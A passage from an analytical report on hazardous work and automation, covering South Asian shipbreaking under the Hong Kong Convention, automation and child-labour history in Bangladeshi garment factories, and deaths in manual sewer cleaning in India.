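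Demand for steel explains that better. Buying the ship took 69% of revenue, so ships go to whoever can pay the owner most, which depends on the local price of the steel. A mill can heat a hull plate and roll it into bars for reinforced concrete without melting it down. Demand for these bars is high in growing economies, and Terao considers this the most important condition for a shipbreaking industry. Old ships supplied about 70% of Taiwan's construction iron and steel in the early 1970s and about half of Bangladesh's steel production in 2009. In Japan, the trade declined after public works stopped accepting bars made from ship plate, whose quality varied too much to meet the national standard.

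Steel demand doesn't explain the move to beaches, though, because Taiwan had met the same demand with cranes. Weak safety and environmental rules probably do. A South Asian breaker in the early 1990s bought almost no equipment and spent little on protecting workers or containing waste, so it could outbid yards that paid for these things. The price difference is still large, with beach yards paying about five times as much for a ship as European yards, according to SBS's *Ships of death*. Part of that difference comes from cheap labour and high steel prices rather than savings on safety. Taiwan also had local reasons to stop breaking ships. The port authority could evict breakers whenever it needed their berths for cargo, and an explosion in 1986 killed many workers.

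Hazardous-waste law came too late to have caused the move. The Basel Convention, which controls international trade in hazardous waste, dates from 1989. The beach yards at Alang, India, opened in 1983, according to Dhawan's *A Classic Case of Waste Dumping or a Latent Opportunity*. Taiwan had also lost its lead by 1989.

#### Did the work become more dangerous?

Terao judges that Kaohsiung, despite its accidents, was much safer than a beach, but gives no death rates for either. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Human costs* cites figures that alarmed India's Supreme Court, of 2 fatal accidents per 1,000 workers in shipbreaking against 0.34 in mining. If the shipbreaking figure is a yearly rate, it is close to the rate in American coal mines in the 1940s. The harm moved to workers elsewhere, as the definition of relocated harm requires, but the cause was a cheaper method without machines. South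 Asian workers also gained tens of thousands of jobs that they evidently wanted.

### What the Hong Kong Convention requires

The Hong Kong Convention, a treaty on ship recycling that governments adopted in 2009, took effect on 26 June 2025. It covers commercial ships of 500 gross tons or more and has three main requirements:

- The owner must keep an inventory of the hazardous materials on board, such as asbestos and heavy metals. Ships already in service have five years to produce one.
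- The owner and the yard must prepare a recycling plan for each ship, which covers the order of work, the safety of workers and the handling of waste.
- The ship may go only to a yard that the authorities of the yard's own country have approved and regularly inspect.

The Convention does not ban beaching, so a yard can get approval with helmets, harnesses, waste storage and sound paperwork while still cutting up ships on tidal mud.

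Supporters of the Basel Convention think the Hong Kong Convention is too weak. Basel treats a ship on its way to the breakers as hazardous waste, so the exporting country needs the importing country's consent, and OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, may not send such waste to developing ones. Shipowners often avoid the rule by selling to a "cash buyer", a middleman who registers the ship under the flag of a lenient country before its last voyage. The Bangladesh Environmental Lawyers Association told SBS that the Hong Kong Convention leaves this loophole open and passes responsibility for the waste to countries that can't dispose of it.

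In *What's happening in ship recycling?* (2026), the shipowners' association BIMCO proposes that the Hong Kong Convention should govern a ship's last voyage and dismantling, and the Basel Convention the resulting waste. Terao gives a better reason for a separate treaty. A ship changes owners, flags and fittings over several decades and is still worth money at the end, so it is hard to hold any one country responsible for it. The Hong Kong Convention instead gives duties to the builder, the owner and the yard. That is sensible, but an owner can still choose a lenient flag.

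Bangladesh's interim government decided in 2025 that both treaties apply to its yards, and the industry objects, according to Eco-Business' *Bangladesh shipbreaking industry opposes stricter environmental standards*. The European Union has a stricter rule, under which EU-flagged ships may be scrapped only at yards on an EU list. In February 2026 that list included no South Asian yards. Schuler's (2026) *Nine Workers Killed at Hong Kong Convention-Certified Shipbreaking Yard in Bangladesh* reports that the European Commission has since proposed adding two beaching yards at Alang. A large majority of the European Parliament objected to the same two yards, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *European Parliament says NO to beaching*.

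### The forecast of 40,000 lost jobs

Shortly before the Convention took effect, Mohammed Zahirul Islam, president of the Bangladeshi shipbreakers' association, told SBS that the Convention would put 40,000 of the industry's 50,000 workers out of a job. Yards without approval could no longer import ships, and only seven of the association's 114 members were approved. Zahirul, who also manages PHP, expected 20 yards to qualify by the end of 2025, while other observers expected about 10.

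The yards did better than the sceptics expected. By early 2026, seventeen had full approval and six more had provisional certificates, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh loses top spot in global shipbreaking*. But the number of ships arriving in Bangladesh fell 32%, from 130 in 2024 to 88 in 2025.

The Convention can explain only part of this drop. Breakers worldwide received 321 ships, down from 409 the year before, because high freight rates kept old ships at sea. If Bangladesh had kept its 2024 share of the total, it would have received about 102 ships. By that rough calculation, the smaller world supply accounts for 28 of the 42 missing ships, and business lost to other countries accounts for the other 14. Bangladeshi breakers also blame a shortage of dollars and high interest rates for the lost business, and arrivals had already halved between 2021 and 2024.

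Nobody seems to have counted the jobs. If they had fallen in step with the ships, about 16,000 of Zahirul's 50,000 workers would have lost their work, well short of 40,000. Even the figure of 50,000 is doubtful:

| Source | Workers in Bangladeshi shipbreaking |
|---|---|
| Sarraf and colleagues, for 2008–09 | 22,000 in the yards |
| Human Rights Watch, since 2020 | about 20,000 |
| AJOT, from the NGO Shipbreaking Platform | 15,000 |
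| Guy, 2025 | 20,000 to 30,000, including indirect jobs |
| Shipbreakers' association, 2025 | more than 50,000 |
| Hossain, 2025 | more than 200,000 |

The lower figures, from a World Bank study, campaigners such as Human Rights Watch (2023) and the trade journal AJOT, agree fairly well. The highest, 200,000, comes from *Bangladesh's Ship Recycling Industry in the Global South* (Hossain, 2025), which describes it in one place as direct jobs and in another as direct and indirect jobs combined. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes in employment, because yards hire workers when ships arrive and dismiss them when they don't. But the yards could not have lost 40,000 jobs if they employed only about 20,000 people.

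There is also no published record of where workers from closed yards went. In September 2025, unions were still asking for a national database of shipbreaking workers, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh's shipbreaking yards remain danger zones* (2025). Most yard workers are migrants from poorer districts, so some have probably gone home, and others may have moved to yards that stayed open. At Kaohsiung, workers went back to building sites whenever there were no ships to break, but Taiwan's economy was growing very fast at the time.

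Delwar Hossain, a ship cutter whose yard risked closure, told SBS that his work paid 600 taka a shift (about 5 US dollars), less than other work, and that the smoke damages cutters' lungs. He was still afraid of losing the job because he had a wife and two children to feed. The general evidence on the effects of job loss, presented later in this report, does not cover these workers.

### Deaths before and after the Convention

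At least 11 workers died and 62 were injured in South Asian yards in 2025, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform. Bangladesh keeps no official count, but the Bangladesh Institute of Labour Studies publishes its own. The table shows the institute's yearly figures, as printed in the Bengali-language newspaper Manab Zamin (2026), alongside ship arrivals reported by The Financial Express.

| Year | Ships | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 100 ships |
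|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 144 | 10 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2021 | 254 | 13 | 43 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 122 | 7 | no figure | 5.7 |
| 2023 | 170 | 7 | 28 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 130 | 7 | 22 | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 88 | 4 | 54 | 4.5 |

The yards had 23 deaths in 2020–2021 and 11 in 2024–2025, while the number of ships fell by almost half. If the death rate per ship had stayed the same, about 13 workers would have died in the later two years, so the drop in ships explains about 10 of the 12 fewer deaths. Safer work may explain the other two, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Ships also differ greatly in size, and some take much longer to break.

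Recorded injuries more than doubled in 2025 although ships became scarcer. Better reporting is a likely reason. In 2018 the same institute recorded 13 deaths but only four injuries, which is hard to believe in work where falling steel is a hazard. The death counts are also uncertain. The founder of a workers' support centre in Chattogram told Guy that between 10 and 22 workers died each year from 2018 to 2022, but the institute recorded only seven deaths for 2022.

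A death rate per worker would be the best measure, but the employment figures conflict too much to calculate one. The four deaths in 2025 amount to 20 per 100,000 workers if the industry employs 20,000 people, but only 2 per 100,000 if it employs 200,000. The lower rate would make Bangladeshi shipbreaking safer than the average American job.

From 26 June 2025, when the Convention took effect, to 14 August 2026, the institute counted 84 accidents, which killed 15 workers and injured 81. At the pace of 2022 to 2024, about eight workers would have died over that period. But nine of the 15 died in a single accident on the last day. Without it the toll would have been six, slightly below the earlier pace. The figures therefore can't show whether the Convention has made the yards safer or more dangerous. IANS reports the 84 accidents as a rising rate but gives no earlier count for comparison.

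#### The deaths at Ferdous Steel

The nine workers, one of them aged 17, died at the Ferdous Steel yard in Chattogram while dismantling the *Rasi*, a liquefied natural gas carrier. Officials found that hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, had collected in a confined tank. The ship had been on the beach for about a year by then, so a test on arrival would have been of little use in judging the air that day. Ferdous Steel held a certificate under the Convention, and according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, government inspectors had taken legal action against the yard a month earlier over repeated safety failures.

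Six workers died in an explosion in September 2024 at SN Corporation, another yard already certified to the Convention's standards. These deaths show that certification doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that certified yards are more dangerous than others. Only approved yards may now import ships, so they do a growing share of the work and will have a growing share of the accidents even if they are safer.

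Certification is also a poor guide to how mechanized a yard is. In 2010 Sarraf and colleagues described Pakistan's yards as the most mechanized in South Asia, yet by mid-2026 BIMCO reported only three Pakistani yards with statements of compliance. In Bangladesh, PHP installed cranes and concrete as well as getting certified, but Hossain found that most yards still relied on hand torches and simple winches.

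Some of the danger comes from how yards organize the work, which cranes and certificates don't change. Labour groups told Manab Zamin that both certified and uncertified yards hand the cutting to contractors, who pass it on to subcontractors. These crews are under pressure to finish quickly, and many yards reportedly ignore an instruction not to cut after 8 p.m. The European Commission similarly concluded that organizational problems, as well as individual mistakes, caused two fatal accidents in 2021 and 2022 at Simsekler, a Turkish yard on the EU list.

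### If the work returned to Europe

When Reuters visited the Ghent yard, it employed about 30 people and handled 35,000 tonnes of metal a year, or nearly 1,200 tonnes per employee. In 2009, Bangladesh broke about 2.5 million tonnes of ships with some 22,000 yard workers, or about 110 tonnes each. At Ghent's pace, roughly 2,100 people could have done the same work. Most would have operated machines, while some would have cut with torches or removed asbestos. They would have worked in filtered masks, under inspectors who can close a yard after a death. Each would almost certainly have faced much less danger, though neither report includes Ghent's accident figures. The other 20,000 jobs would have disappeared, and the remaining 2,100 would have gone to Europeans.

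European yards already have room for more ships, but price is the obstacle, and several yards have closed. Peter Wyntin, who runs demolition at Ghent, told Guy that the yard had lost a 13,000-tonne Italian ferry containing 400 tonnes of asbestos to a Turkish competitor. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *The EU Circular Economy Act risks missing the boat on ship recycling* argues for bringing the work back because European steelmakers need scrap, and estimates that European-owned ships could supply up to 12 million tonnes a year. Breaking that much at Ghent's pace would take about 10,000 workers.

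A safe yard in Chattogram is a better comparison for the workers there. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants shipping companies to pay for solid platforms there in place of the beach. PHP spent $10 million on its upgrade, and the shipbreakers' association puts the cost at 300 million to 1 billion taka (roughly $2.5 million to $8 million) per yard. Sarraf and colleagues concluded in 2010 that Bangladeshi yards made enough profit to adopt safer and cleaner methods and stay competitive. Many owners still can't borrow the money, because the environment ministry classes shipbreaking as a "red" industry and banks that will finance the purchase of a ship refuse to finance the floor and cranes.

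## Garment work: dismissed children, knitting machines and sewing robots

In the early 1990s, Bangladeshi garment factories dismissed tens of thousands of children without replacing them with machines. What happened to the children gives some idea of what people lose when a bad job disappears and nothing replaces it. The same factories began to automate about twenty years later, some tasks well before others. Computer-controlled machines now cut cloth and knit sweaters, but people still guide most seams under the needle.

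### The children dismissed after the Harkin bill

In 1992 the US senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban imports of goods made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but the threat led to dismissals in Bangladesh, whose garment industry sold 60% of its products to the United States. According to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997), between 50,000 and 75,000 children under 14 worked in the factories in 1992, most of them girls and all of them illegally. After Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993, employers dismissed about 50,000 children.

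These numbers are rough. Estimates of how many children the industry employed ranged from 10,000 to 70,000, with officials and factory owners giving the lower figures. Accounts also differ on whether most of the dismissals came soon after the bill or closer to 1995, when owners were about to become responsible for any child still on the premises.

UNICEF, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and local charities later traced some of the children and found them crushing stone, hustling on the street or in prostitution, all of which UNICEF considered more hazardous and exploitative than making clothes. Others were in unsafe workshops that paid less. Several mothers had given up their jobs to look after their dismissed children. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan, was asked why foreign buyers objected to her work and answered, "They loathe us, don't they?" in an interview on Shahidul News, the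 website of the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam. Her wages had supported her and her grandmother.

The follow-up visits are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. UNICEF doesn't report how many children the visitors traced, how they chose them, or how many were in each kind of work. No one compared the dismissed children with others who had kept their jobs. Visitors would have found a child breaking stones by the road more easily than one who had gone home to a village or into domestic service. Some children did better. Rakib, a ten-year-old whom UNICEF interviewed for another purpose, had lost his factory job for being under age and was at school.

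The finding has also been repeated in stronger terms. UNICEF says only that some of the children ended up in prostitution, but in *Hearts and Heads*, a 2001 column for The New York Times, the economist Paul Krugman cited Oxfam for the claim that a "significant number" had.

Still, the basic finding is plausible, because most of the other work open to these children was worse. A 1995 study found Bangladeshi children in more than 300 kinds of jobs outside the export industries, including brick-making, stone-breaking and rag-picking. Garment factories generally paid children more than these jobs did. The evidence supports the claim that some of the dismissed children moved into more dangerous work, but it isn't enough to establish whether most of them did.

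### What the 1995 agreement changed

In July 1995 the factory owners' association, the BGMEA, signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO. Factories would remove all workers under 14 within four months and hire no more. Each child would get a school place and a monthly stipend, and the factory would offer the child's job to a qualified adult in the family. Owners also promised not to dismiss any of the children until a survey had counted them and alternatives were in place.

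The stipend was 300 taka a month. Shilpi, a 14-year-old who folded shirts in a Dhaka factory, told UNICEF's researchers that she earned 400, so the stipend would have replaced three quarters of her wage. Children who did better-paid tasks stood to lose much more.

The survey found 10,500 children in 1,821 factories, and by October 1996 more than 4,000 were in the new schools. By May 1998 enrolment had passed 9,740, in 353 schools, according to New Tactics, which collects case studies for human rights campaigners. The project went on finding children for years, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* gives a total of 27,923 withdrawn from the factories, nearly three times the number in the survey. Either the survey missed many children or factories kept hiring them.

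Only about a third of the children withdrawn seem to have gone to the project's schools. Some didn't qualify because they were too old or had already been to primary school. Others needed the money, and the partners stopped paying the stipend under a second agreement in 2000.

The agreement succeeded in getting children out of export factories. More than 40% of the association's factories employed children under 14 in 1995, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and by 2003 inspectors were finding them in about 1%. But the first school didn't open until January 1996, too late to replace the job for most of the 50,000 children.

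The inspectors also visited only the association's members, so the scheme left out small workshops that take on subcontracted orders. Household surveys can pick up workers in these shops. Two decades after the agreement, one such survey, described in The Jordan Times' *Mending Bangladesh’s garment industry*, identified 3,367 women and girls who worked in clothing, mostly around the big factory districts. About 100 of them (3%) were between 10 and 13 years old, below the legal age, and another 11% were between 14 and 17.

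### Why machines learned to knit before they could sew

A machine can easily handle material whose position is always known. In a cutting room, workers spread cloth flat on a table in dozens of layers and cover it with a sheet of plastic. A pump then sucks the air out from below, which turns the stack into a firm block. A knife can follow a computer drawing through all the layers at once, and nobody has to pick up a piece until the cutting is over.

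Knitting is even easier to automate because the machine makes the cloth itself. It feeds in yarn under steady tension and holds every loop on a needle in a known position. The computer only has to control whether each needle forms a new loop, holds the old one or skips it in each row. Bangladeshis call these machines "jacquards", after the loom attachment that first selected threads automatically. They can also shape the front, back and sleeves of a sweater as they knit, which leaves little to cut.

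In sewing, the cloth is loose. The operator takes one piece from a pile, lays it on another, lines up the edges and feeds both under the needle at the same speed. The pieces sag, stretch and curl, and often have different shapes. The curved top of a sleeve is usually a little longer than the armhole it goes into, so the operator has to ease in the extra length with her fingertips while the machine runs. A robot has trouble even picking up a single piece, because air passes through cloth and a suction gripper may lift two layers or none. When the factory switches from a cotton shirt to a slippery blouse, a person adjusts within a few hours, but an engineer may have to set the robot up again.

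Engineers have tried several ways to solve this problem. The American company Sewbo stiffens fabric with a plastic that later washes out, so that an ordinary industrial robot can handle it like card. SoftWear Automation, in Atlanta, uses cameras to track the cloth and corrects its position as it moves. CreateMe, in California, glues the pieces together instead of sewing them. Each method suits some garments and fabrics better than others.

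A cheaper option is to automate one awkward step and leave the rest to people. In a Bangladeshi factory described in FashionUnited's *Study*, attaching a certain type of pocket used to take seven workers and now takes three, using a machine that holds the pieces in place. Factories can therefore cut many sewing jobs before any robot can make a whole shirt.

### What happened in the sweater factories

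Knitting a sweater by hand-operated machine meant standing at a frame and pushing a heavy carriage back and forth. At the Mohammadi Group, which supplies H&M and Zara, hundreds of people did this for up to 10 hours a day, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company began phasing out the work in 2012 and finished about five years later, replacing some 500 workers with automated machines. The few who remain in the knitting rooms program designs and clean the machines.

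Softex Sweater Industries, near Dhaka, went from 700 knitting workers to 22, bdnews24.com reported in *Automation brings both prospects and risks to Bangladesh's apparel industry* (2019). About 120 machines now run around the clock in an air-conditioned room, and one worker can look after five of them.

Low wages didn't prevent this, and a rough calculation shows why. Factory owners quoted in Bangla Tribune's *RMG automation won’t reduce scope for manual labour* said a jacquard machine cost 1.5 million taka. Softex's 120 machines would therefore have cost 180 million taka, or about 265,000 taka for each of the 678 jobs they replaced. The lowest legal wage in the industry was 8,000 taka a month in 2019, so the saved wages would have covered the price of the machines in less than three years even if every knitter had earned the minimum. Most earned more, which shortens the period, though electricity,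 repairs and interest lengthen it.

Rubana Huq, who ran Mohammadi, told the Journal that it made no sense "to slow ourselves down". The owners don't say they automated to help knitters, but the workers who kept their jobs did benefit. FashionUnited reports a study in which 85% of those who had moved from semi-automatic to automatic machines felt less physical strain, especially in knitting. That figure excludes people who had lost their jobs.

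The workers gained some relief but lost some income. Machines that make 200 pieces an hour instead of 50 or 60 reduce the need for overtime, which many garment workers rely on to earn a living wage. Wood (2025), writing for the website Bangladesh Beyond the Label, describes workers who had more leisure and better skills but took home less pay during high inflation.

The Bangladesh Labour Foundation, a workers' organization, and researchers at BRAC University in Dhaka made the best recent attempt to measure job losses across the industry. They surveyed 429 workers in three districts between August and October 2024. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh report finds automation in RMG sector cuts workforce by 30%* gives the main result. The table lists the survey's more detailed figures, as Just Style reported them, alongside the individual factories.

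| Where | Fall in workers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Knitting unit at Softex | 97% | *Automation brings both prospects and risks to Bangladesh's apparel industry* |
| Spreading fabric, one factory | 86% | FashionUnited |
| Attaching pockets, one factory | 57% | FashionUnited |
| Cutting, 2024 survey | 48% | Just Style |
| Sweater factories, per production line | 37% | Just Style |
| Woven-garment factories, per production line | 27% | Just Style |
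| Sewing, 2024 survey | 27% | Just Style |

Reporters naturally visit the most dramatic factories, and the survey suggests that Softex is far from typical. But the survey is limited because it relied on answers from a few hundred workers rather than payrolls and took place during months of political upheaval and factory unrest.

Even if each production line needs 37% fewer workers, total employment can hold steady if factories open enough new lines. Sweater factories would need 59% more lines to employ as many people as before, and woven-garment factories would need 37% more lines. Growth on that scale is possible, since the industry had about 290,000 workers in 1993, by official figures, and has around four million today. Jolly Talukdar, a union leader, told Bangla Tribune that many workers lost well-paid jobs when the jacquards arrived, but that few became unemployed because the factories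 were expanding. If that is right, the harm to most of the knitters was lower pay rather than unemployment, but this depended on growth that might not happen next time.

Industry representatives quoted in Apparel Resources' *Automation lifts Bangladesh's garment output, accelerates job losses* blame job losses on unreliable gas supplies and financial trouble as well as automation. These problems have forced textile mills to cut back and left even automated machinery idle.

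### Did machines push women out?

Women made up about 85% of Bangladeshi garment workers in the mid-1990s. The Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies puts their share at 56% in 2014 and 53% in 2023. Many Bangladeshis blame automation for the decline, and the 2024 survey seems to support them. According to Voice7 News, displaced workers were disproportionately women, older people and those with little education, and many were helpers, who fetch, trim and fold for the sewing machine operators. Wood adds that men hold most of the jobs on the new machines because women rarely get the training.

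However, the timing doesn't fit well. Mohammadi started to replace its knitters in 2012, and most of its competitors followed later. By 2014 women's share had already fallen by nearly 30 percentage points, so automatic knitting can't have caused most of the decline. Some of that drop may not be real, because the early and late figures come from different surveys. Also, many of the workers on the hand-driven knitting frames were men, and dismissing them would have raised women's share.

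The smaller decline since 2014 is harder to explain because very small changes in the workforce could produce it. In a factory with 100 workers, 56 of them women, suppose machines removed 30 jobs, 19 of them held by women. Women's share would fall to 53%, though they would have lost only two more jobs than the 17 or so proportional to their numbers. The share would fall just as far if the factory dismissed nobody and hired six more men.

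Factories probably did hire more men. The minimum wage rose from 3,000 taka a month in 2010 to 12,500 at the end of 2023, which made the work more attractive to men with other choices. Long hours and a lack of childcare also drive many women out in their thirties. Even the helpers' job losses may be partly due to higher wages. Talukdar said that factories went from two helpers per operator to one when a new pay scale came in, a cut they could make without new machines.

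So automation has probably contributed to the recent decline, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that an industry that once employed mostly women now employs almost as many men. To settle the matter, researchers would have to track women's hiring and dismissals in factories that automated and in similar ones that didn't.

### The forecast and the robots

In 2016 the ILO published *ASEAN in Transformation*, a set of reports on technology and jobs in Southeast Asia. It warned that automation put 64% of wage workers in textiles, clothing and footwear at high risk in Indonesia, 86% in Vietnam and 88% in Cambodia. Many newspapers took this to mean that the jobs would soon disappear.

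The ILO had borrowed its method from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated the probability that computers could take over each of several hundred occupations. They gave sewing machine operators 89%. The ILO counted everyone whose occupation scored above 70% as at high risk. Since most people in a garment factory operate sewing machines, the totals for Cambodia and Vietnam depend heavily on that one rating. Frey and Osborne were also judging what machines might be able to do within a decade or two, and left open whether anyone would find it worth paying for.

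Adidas soon provided a test of the second question. It opened two highly automated "Speedfactories", one in Germany and one near Atlanta, to make running shoes close to its customers. In November 2019 it announced that it would close both and move some of the technology to suppliers in Vietnam and China. Adidas had planned for the two factories to make about a million pairs a year in total, at a time when it was selling about 400 million.

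The closure is poor evidence that robots can't replace garment workers, though many people saw it as proof. The factories made shoes with knitted uppers and used a lot of bonding, so they avoided most of the difficulty of sewing limp cloth. Adidas gave up making a limited range of shoes in rich countries, far from the suppliers of soles and laces. It kept using the machines in Asia, where they could still replace workers.

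Ten years after the ILO's forecast, robots that sew without a person guiding the cloth mostly handle flat, repetitive pieces, and Cambodia's factories employ more people than they did in 2016. But the period covered by the forecast hasn't ended, and robotics companies are now training general-purpose robots to handle limp cloth using recordings of garment workers' hands. The 27% fall in sewing workers per line in Bangladesh also suggests that it is a mistake to watch only for sewing robots, because factories can cut a quarter of their sewing staff with pocket machines, automatic thread trimmers and better-organized lines.

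### What a worker loses with the job

Philosophers have long argued over whether a sweatshop wrongs workers it makes better off. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested in Ethiopia whether such jobs do make workers better off, and the results surprised them.

For *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018), Blattman and Dercon worked with five Ethiopian firms, including textile and shoe factories and commercial farms, that had more suitable applicants than vacancies. They assigned almost 1,000 of these applicants, mostly young women, to three groups by lottery. One group got the job offer, another got $300 and some business training, and the third got neither and was free to look for work anywhere, including in other factories. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are very likely to be effects of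 the offers.

About a third of those who took the factory jobs quit within a month, and 77% had left by the end of the year. The jobs offered more hours but lower hourly pay than the informal work the control group found, such as petty trading or casual labour, so the job offer made little difference to income. But it harmed people's health, raising the rate of serious health problems by about one percentage point for every month of industrial work. The group given cash earned 33% more than the control group.

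After five years, nearly all of these effects had disappeared. Blattman, Dercon and Simon Franklin went back to the same people for *Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Jobs on Youth* (2022) and found the three groups almost identical in work, income and health. Most grant recipients had given up their small businesses. The health damage from the factories also seemed to have been temporary, which makes the first-year results less damning. On this evidence, applicants who missed out on one of these jobs lost very little, and a cash grant was better than a job for a while.

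Rachel Heath and Mushfiq Mobarak reached a much more favourable view of factory work in *Manufacturing Growth and the Lives of Bangladeshi Women* (2015). They surveyed 1,395 households in 60 villages outside Dhaka, some within commuting distance of garment factories and some not. Because the factories' locations weren't random, they combined three comparisons: between near and distant villages, between the years before and after factories opened, and between girls and their brothers. If villages near factories simply had richer families or better schools, the boys should have benefited too.

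Girls who grew up near the factories stayed at school longer and married later. A girl with the average exposure of 6.4 years was about 28% less likely to marry in a given year and 29% less likely to have a child. She also gained about a year and a half of schooling relative to her brothers. Heath and Mobarak attribute these changes to older girls taking jobs and putting off marriage, and to younger girls staying at school. Factories pay more to workers who can read and count, which gave parents a reason to educate their daughters.

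The effect on schooling is the more disputed of the two. Asadullah and Wahhaj report in *Bangladesh’s garment industry* that fewer girls are typically enrolled in places with a lot of garment employment. Both findings could be true. Factory districts attract poor rural families whose daughters might have left school early anywhere, and a simple comparison of places can't separate this from the effect of the factories. Heath and Mobarak's comparison with brothers deals with much of this problem, but it wouldn't cover families who moved into the city slums. The prospect of a factory wage may well also lead a 15-year-old to leave school while encouraging her younger sister to stay.

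The Ethiopian and Bangladeshi results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different losses. Blattman and Dercon measured what happens to an applicant who misses one job while the factories stay open and other work is available. Heath and Mobarak measured what happens to a whole village when an industry arrives, including to girls who never work in a factory. A girl of eight can gain from the prospect of a job that a woman of twenty finds exhausting and quits after three months. Blattman and Dercon also looked mainly at income and health over five years, while Heath and Mobarak looked at marriage and schooling, which respond to opportunities over a whole childhood. Young women in rural Bangladesh in the 1990s, when early marriage was the norm, probably also had fewer alternatives than the Ethiopian applicants.

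The harm from automation therefore depends on how widely it spreads. A knitter whom Softex dismissed while other factories were hiring was somewhat like the Ethiopian control group, although losing a job that a family already depends on is usually worse than never getting it. If machines closed off garment work across Bangladesh, girls still at primary school would lose out too, because their parents would have one less reason to keep them there. Surveys of displaced workers would not include these girls. The damage might be smaller than the gains Heath and Mobarak found, because a mother who stayed at school until sixteen may want the same for her daughter even without a factory nearby.

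## Sewer cleaning in India: a banned job that machines have not ended

Indian law has required towns to clean sewers with machines since 2013, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ordered governments to end manual sewer cleaning altogether. Workers still climb into sewers and septic tanks, and dozens die there every year. Employers in coal mines and sweater factories bought machines to save money, but Indian governments have promoted sewer machines mainly to protect workers, and so far that has not been enough to end manual cleaning.

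### Who does the work

Manual scavenging means removing human excreta by hand from dry latrines (toilets without a flush), open drains or railway tracks. Indian law separately covers sewers and septic tanks (underground chambers that hold a building's sewage). Cleaning them by hand counts as "hazardous cleaning" if the employer does not provide the required protective gear, equipment and precautions. This distinction affects official death counts and the help workers can claim.

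Caste largely determines who does both kinds of work. JURIST's *India Supreme Court orders hike in compensation and total eradication* (2023) describes a tradition in which the groups at the bottom are left the occupations that higher castes despise, and are then branded unclean. NDTV's *Over 67% Sewer, Septic Tank Workers From Scheduled Caste* reports that of the 54,574 sewer and septic tank workers whose details the government has checked, 37,060 (68%) belong to the Scheduled Castes. "Scheduled Castes" is the official term for the Dalit castes, long treated as untouchable, who made up about 17% of the population at the 2011 census.

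Only 8% of the workers came from the general category, which includes the upper castes. If caste played no part in recruitment, that share would be several times higher. DT Next's *Septic Tank cleaning occupational activity, not caste-based* reports that the government nevertheless told parliament the work is based on occupation rather than caste.

### How the gas kills

Bacteria in stagnant sewage give off methane and hydrogen sulphide, the gas that officials found in the tank at Ferdous Steel. Hydrogen sulphide is heavier than air, so it collects at the bottom of a manhole. Sludge traps more of the gas, and a worker who steps in the sludge or breaks up a blockage can release it in a sudden burst.

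At low concentrations, hydrogen sulfide smells of rotten eggs. At around 100 parts per million it deadens the sense of smell, so people can no longer smell it as the concentration rises to more dangerous levels. At several hundred parts per million it can make a person collapse within a few breaths, because it stops the body's cells from using oxygen. Methane is not poisonous, but it can displace the air in a closed tank.

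A worker who faints may drown in the sewage, and anyone who climbs in to help breathes the same gas. In July 2017 four men died in a rainwater tank at a Delhi farmhouse, unaware that the owner was draining toilet waste into it. One man's son went in after him and fainted, but others pulled him out in time, according to Scroll's *Delhi is trying to end manual scavenging by using sewer cleaning machines*. If the tank was short of oxygen, a filter mask would not have been enough, and the men would have needed air from a cylinder or a hose.

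### What the law requires

Parliament banned the employment of manual scavengers and the building of dry latrines in 1993. *The Prohibition of Employment as Manual Scavengers and their Rehabilitation Act, 2013* (CaseMine, 2013) extended the ban to hazardous cleaning. An employer who breaks the ban on hazardous cleaning faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 200,000 rupees, or up to five years and 500,000 rupees for a repeat offence.

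The law is weaker than these penalties make it seem, because courts can take up a case only if someone complains within three months. It also entitles manual scavengers to cash, housing support, job training and cheap loans, but provides nothing similar for people who clean sewers.

The Supreme Court has tried to fill that gap. In 2014 it ordered payments of 1 million rupees to the family of each person who had died in sewer work since 1993. In 2023 it raised the sum to 3 million rupees (a little over $30,000) and extended rehabilitation to sewer workers and their families. In *Dr. Balram Singh versus Union of India*, Justice Bhat (2023) also told governments to phase out manual sewer cleaning, to stop contractors from sending anyone into a sewer for any reason, and to cancel a contract after a death.

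Bhat held that sewer work without protective gear and cleaning devices is forced labour even if the worker agreed, because someone who would otherwise go hungry has little real choice. French courts had also put dignity above Wackenheim's consent, but his work was fairly safe.

The bodies that should enforce these rules hardly function. Bhat found that a national monitoring committee that must meet every six months had met seven times in ten years. In July 2026 the Supreme Court asked the top officials of 15 states to explain why it should not start contempt proceedings against them (Yadav, *Supreme Court issues contempt notices to 15 States for non-compliance*). In September the Bombay High Court struck down a Maharashtra policy that absolved the state (Benwal, 2026, *Reached Moon But Caste System Continues*).

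### Counting the dead

The government says that 498 people died cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026, and that nobody died from manual scavenging. NDTV's *Nearly 500 Died While Cleaning Sewers Or Septic Tanks Since 2019* (2026) reports that officials class all 498 deaths as hazardous cleaning instead.

Officials also say there are no manual scavengers left. Surveys in 2013 and 2018 identified 58,098, but one in 2024–25 found none in any district. There is good reason to doubt such surveys. Bhat notes that the military authorities at Agra reported demolishing 574 latrines of the kind emptied by hand, yet claimed to have no manual scavengers.

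Campaigners count many more deaths than the government does. The Wire (2026) reports that the Safai Karmachari Andolan, a movement against manual scavenging, recorded 593 from January 2021 to July 2026. The official figure to the end of June was 332. *55 dead in five months* (Bhoomi, 2026) reports that a Dalit and Adivasi rights group counted 55 deaths in five months of 2026. The government reported 16 for the first half of the year.

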